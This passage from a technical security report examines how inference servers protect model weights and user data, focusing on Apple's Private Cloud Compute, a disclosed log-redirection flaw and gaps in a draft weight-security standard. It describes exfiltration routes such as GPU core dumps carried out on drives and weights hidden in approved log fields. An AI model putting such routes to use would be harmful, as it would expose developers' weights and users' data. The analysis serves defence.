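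- **A hardware limit on outgoing data.** A full dump of the model would leave too slowly to be useful to a thief. The draft doesn't set a figure for the limit.

The first two rules might not stop GPU core dumps. These are a feature of NVIDIA's own driver, which the company has to approve anyway, and an environment variable turns them on without any new code. The dump would be inside the enclave, where the limit on outgoing data applies. But the draft allows larger transfers on encrypted physical media, so an engineer might carry a crash dump out on a drive for analysis. The draft also requires one of the company's most trusted staff to help authorise "weight operations", but a company could easily forget to count a crash dump as one.

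The omission is partly deliberate, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most others to later versions. Turning off core dumps takes minutes and can wait, but locks on hardware debug interfaces need an early start because chipmakers have to design them into the chip. NVIDIA already disables JTAG in confidential computing mode, but the draft's list of features to demand from chipmakers omits debug interfaces. A later version could add them and require the key server to reject any GPU with an open debug interface.

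The draft's isolated network also complicates attestation, because servers with no outside connection can't use NVIDIA's online verification service. NVIDIA offers local verification for such cases but warns that the local list of revoked certificates may be out of date. Somebody would have to bring in updates regularly, or the key server might release the weights' key to a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has already revoked.

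## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, inference servers without debuggers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, runs AI models on servers that have no remote login and no debugger. It handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. For example, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that a Mac proofreads text itself but sends it to PCC to be summarized. Apple designed PCC to protect users' data. Much of the design would also protect model weights, but some of its main safeguards would not.

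### What Apple left out

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how troubleshooting can expose data on an ordinary cloud service. An administrator who backs up a live server during an outage may accidentally copy users' data, and criminals try to steal administrators' credentials to get the same access. Apple considers emergency access exceptionally difficult to limit while somebody is using it, so the company built servers without it.

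A PCC server, which Apple calls a node, has no remote shell, the usual way to log in and type commands. It also has no interactive debugger, and staff can't switch on Developer Mode or install debugging tools during an emergency. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and nobody can add to the approved code while the node is running. This prevents just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new machine code as it runs.

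PCC has no general-purpose logging either. Only logs and metrics that Apple has defined and audited in advance can leave a node. An operator can give a monitoring agent a similar fixed list of fields, but an intruder can't simply edit PCC's list, because signed software enforces it.

PCC deletes a user's data once it has returned the response. Each node also generates new random encryption keys for its data volume every time it restarts, which makes anything written there earlier unreadable. A crash dump saved to that volume would presumably become unreadable too.

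### How outsiders can check

Apple lets outsiders verify much of this through its published software:

1. Apple adds a cryptographic measurement of each production release to a public log. It can't remove an entry without somebody being able to detect it.
2. It publishes the release's software within 90 days.
3. Before sending a request, a user's device checks the node's attestation. It encrypts the request only for nodes whose measurements match a release in the log.
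4. Researchers can download the software, compare it with the log and search it for a shell or a debugger.

A release may be in use for weeks before outsiders can inspect it, but Apple can't hide it afterwards.

Researchers can also run a release themselves. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced a virtual copy of a node that runs on a Mac and lets them modify and debug the software. It comes with demonstration models, so they can use a debugger without access to users' requests or production servers. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

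These checks have limits. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple publishes only part of the source code, and that researchers can't rebuild the software from it to confirm that the source matches the software. The compiled programs are also harder to read because they lack function names.

Their tests of the live service found differences from Apple's documentation. A device presents digital tokens to prove that it may use PCC. The published source code checks the signature on one of these tokens, but PCC still answered when the researchers replaced that signature with zeros. Tokens meant for a single use worked two to five times. Neither fault exposed weights or let outsiders use PCC without a valid token, but the missing signature check suggests that a safeguard can appear in published code and still be switched off in production.

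Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a security company's 2024 assessment based only on Apple's announcement, called the conventional security design excellent. It also noted that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can prove to users. An outside audit can cover some of what published software can't show. Apple (2026) released a public audit report (SOC 3) on its controls over the system that provisions PCC nodes, covering May 2025 to April 2026.

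### A flaw that redirected the logs

In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* described a way around the restricted logging. The program that sets up a node when it boots mishandled file paths, so an attacker who could tamper with the set-up could write files as root. A researcher called Drinor used this flaw to send the node's logs to an outside server.

According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the redirected logs included each prompt's length in tokens, the delay before the first token, request identifiers and the app that made the request. The article didn't list prompts or weights among the exposed data. Drinor tested the flaw only in Apple's virtual copy, so the logs may differ from those that Apple's operators see.

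MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10 and records no known exploitation. An attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network. Apple fixed the flaw and paid Drinor $150,000, the maximum it advertises for exposing users' data from such a position.

Attestation wouldn't have revealed the tampering. It confirmed that the node had the approved software but didn't cover the writable files that control how that software behaves, so a node with redirected logs could look identical to a clean one.

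The same gap matters on GPU servers, where a company could attest every program and still miss the environment variable that turns on core dumps. The company should therefore attest the start-up settings too, or build them into the signed software.

### The move to Google Cloud

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced an expansion of PCC beyond its own data centres. The most demanding requests, such as those that need complex reasoning, can now run on Google Cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the core requirements haven't changed, including the ban on privileged access to running nodes. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only releases it has approved. Apple also promised to publish all the binaries, as it does for its own servers.

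The new servers don't have Apple's chips, so the company had to rebuild the protections that depended on them.

| | Apple's data centres | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Apple silicon | Intel CPUs and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs |
| Basis for trusting the hardware | Apple's Secure Enclave | Google's Titan chip; at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak user data |
| Protection of decryption keys | Secure Enclave | A separate confidential virtual machine |
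| Checks on hardware supply | Detailed images of components, tamper switches and an outside observer | A permanent record of every machine in the fleet |
| Access for researchers | A virtual copy on a Mac | Public tools and live nodes in a research mode |

Google Cloud says that Titan helps ensure the integrity of the boot process, while the Intel and NVIDIA features protect data in use. Apple also applies its rules on access and publication to the firmware, the host's operating system and the software inside the virtual machine, because it treats each as a part that could expose data. Google Cloud developed the host software with Apple and describes it as open source. Apple's approach is stricter than that of an ordinary confidential virtual machine, whose owner typically can't inspect the host's software.

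Apple said in June that the new servers would gradually reach full protections during a summer preview, so the announcement describes both a working system and a target. Research nodes also need to be strictly separated from production nodes, because the research mode gives outsiders deeper access to real hardware. Apple's post doesn't explain how it separates them. A sensible design would make research nodes fail the check that users' devices perform, much as a GPU in DevTools mode fails attestation.

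Apple's 2024 and 2026 announcements don't mention crash reports. The contents list of Apple's PCC security guide, reproduced by ConductAtlas, includes "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities", so Apple evidently kept some way to diagnose faults. Apple's rules suggest that an error code or a stack trace could leave a node if Apple had approved that field in advance, but a copy of raw memory could not. On Google Cloud, judging by the design, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode should also prevent GPU core dumps, as long as the GPUs use the On setting.

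### When a server starts returning errors

Suppose each node answers 10,000 requests an hour and normally fails on 10, but one node starts failing on 300. Apple says its engineers receive a small set of operational metrics, which almost certainly includes an error count, so they would probably notice quickly. The table shows what they could do next.

| Usual response | On a PCC node | Basis |
|---|---|---|
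| Compare error rates and delays | Possible for approved metrics | Partly inferred |
| Log in or attach a debugger | Impossible | Apple's description |
| Read the failed prompts | Impossible | Apple's description |
| Turn on more detailed logging | Only for fields that Apple has already approved | Inferred |
| Save the node's memory | Probably impossible | Inferred |
| Stop sending requests to the node | Probably possible | Inferred |
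| Restart the node | Probably possible, but erases its data volume | Partly inferred |
| Reproduce the fault elsewhere | Possible on a test system | Partly inferred |

The engineers would first check whether other nodes have the same problem. If only one node fails while others with the same software and settings work, the hardware is the likely cause, and the engineers can take the node out of service to test or replace it. If every node with a new release fails, they can return to the previous release if users' devices still accept it. They can make either decision without looking inside a running node.

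A fault that depends on the content of a prompt is harder to find, because errors would be spread over all the nodes and might begin without a software change. If the approved logs include prompt lengths, engineers might notice, for example, that most failures involve prompts longer than 8,000 tokens, and send artificial prompts of that length to a test system. But if only certain wording triggers the fault, the length won't help much, and someone would have to volunteer a prompt that failed.

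Engineers also couldn't normally trace a complaint about a wrong summary to a particular PCC node. PCC hides users' identities from its load balancers, the systems that distribute requests among nodes, and sends requests through a relay run by another company, which conceals users' network addresses. OpenAI's engineers, by contrast, could trace a reported Codex conversation to the hardware that had produced it.

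If the existing logs aren't enough, Apple can add a field to them in a new release, which it must then review, sign and enter in the public log. If each release took two days, an investigation that needed three new fields, each chosen after seeing the results of the last, would take six days. An engineer with a debugger might get the same answers in an afternoon. Adding several fields at once would be faster, but each extra field makes the logs more likely to expose something private.

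In 2024, Trail of Bits thought Apple might be giving up some reliability for privacy, and that PCC's metrics might not reveal drift, a gradual change in users' requests that makes a model less accurate. Apple can measure accuracy with its own test questions, but these won't show how real requests have changed. Apple hasn't published figures on how long its engineers take to fix faults in PCC, so it isn't clear how much the design reduces reliability.

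### From protecting prompts to protecting weights

A node can delete a prompt after a few seconds, but it has to keep the weights for as long as it runs the model. Deleting data after each request therefore doesn't protect the weights. Clearing the data volume at restart doesn't protect them either, because the node then loads the model again.

Apple limits the damage from a compromised node by having a user's device encrypt each request for only a few nodes. If the device chose 10 out of 1,000, one compromised node could decrypt about 1 percent of requests. This method doesn't protect model weights, because a compromised node that held the whole model would expose all of them. Running the model on more nodes also gives a thief more places to steal it from.

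The restricted logs, on the other hand, probably protect weights even better than they protect users. A few words from a prompt can reveal an illness or a password, so Apple has to examine every field. The prompt lengths and delays that Drinor obtained are a privacy problem, but a thief can't rebuild a model from them. The main risk to weights, as with a monitoring agent, is that an intruder hides pieces of the model in approved fields.

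Private Cloud Compute's ban on shells and debuggers removes easy ways for an administrator to copy device memory, whether it holds user data or model weights. Apple also describes integrity protection for its model files, which prevents tampering but doesn't by itself keep the files secret. To keep them secret, a developer would also need a key server that checks attestation.

Publishing the software doesn't require publishing the weights, as Apple's use of demonstration models shows. A frontier developer may still want to keep its inference code secret, especially its GPU kernels. It could show the code to an independent auditor instead of publishing it. Users' devices enforce Apple's rules by not sending requests to unapproved nodes, much as the developer's key server would withhold the weights from unapproved servers.

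Apple built its original inference software in Swift, which is compiled in advance, whereas Trail of Bits notes that just-in-time compilation is common in machine-learning software. A developer whose engine depends on just-in-time compilation would have to compile its GPU kernels before each release or give up part of Apple's protection. Apple's announcement about Google Cloud doesn't specify which option Apple chose for NVIDIA's GPUs.

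According to Dittmar and colleagues, PCC also kept the same model throughout their experiments between December 2025 and early March 2026. A frontier developer may change its models, instructions and inference software several times in such a period. But PCC has become more complicated since 2024. The contents list of Apple's guide now includes agents that use tools, image generation and video analysis, so the design can accommodate more than a single fixed service.

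In November 2025 Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute. It runs Google's frontier Gemini models on the company's own AI chips in a protected environment, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google says the system provisions its model servers only after they pass attestation. This is good evidence that frontier models can run on attested servers, but a server can pass attestation with a debugger installed if the approved software includes one.

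A developer that changes its software every day could automate building and signing releases, and reserve human review for changes that add a tool, open a network connection or send out new data. It might also let engineers adjust some settings without a new release, as Apple does. Any setting that affects logging or core dumps should go through the same review as code.
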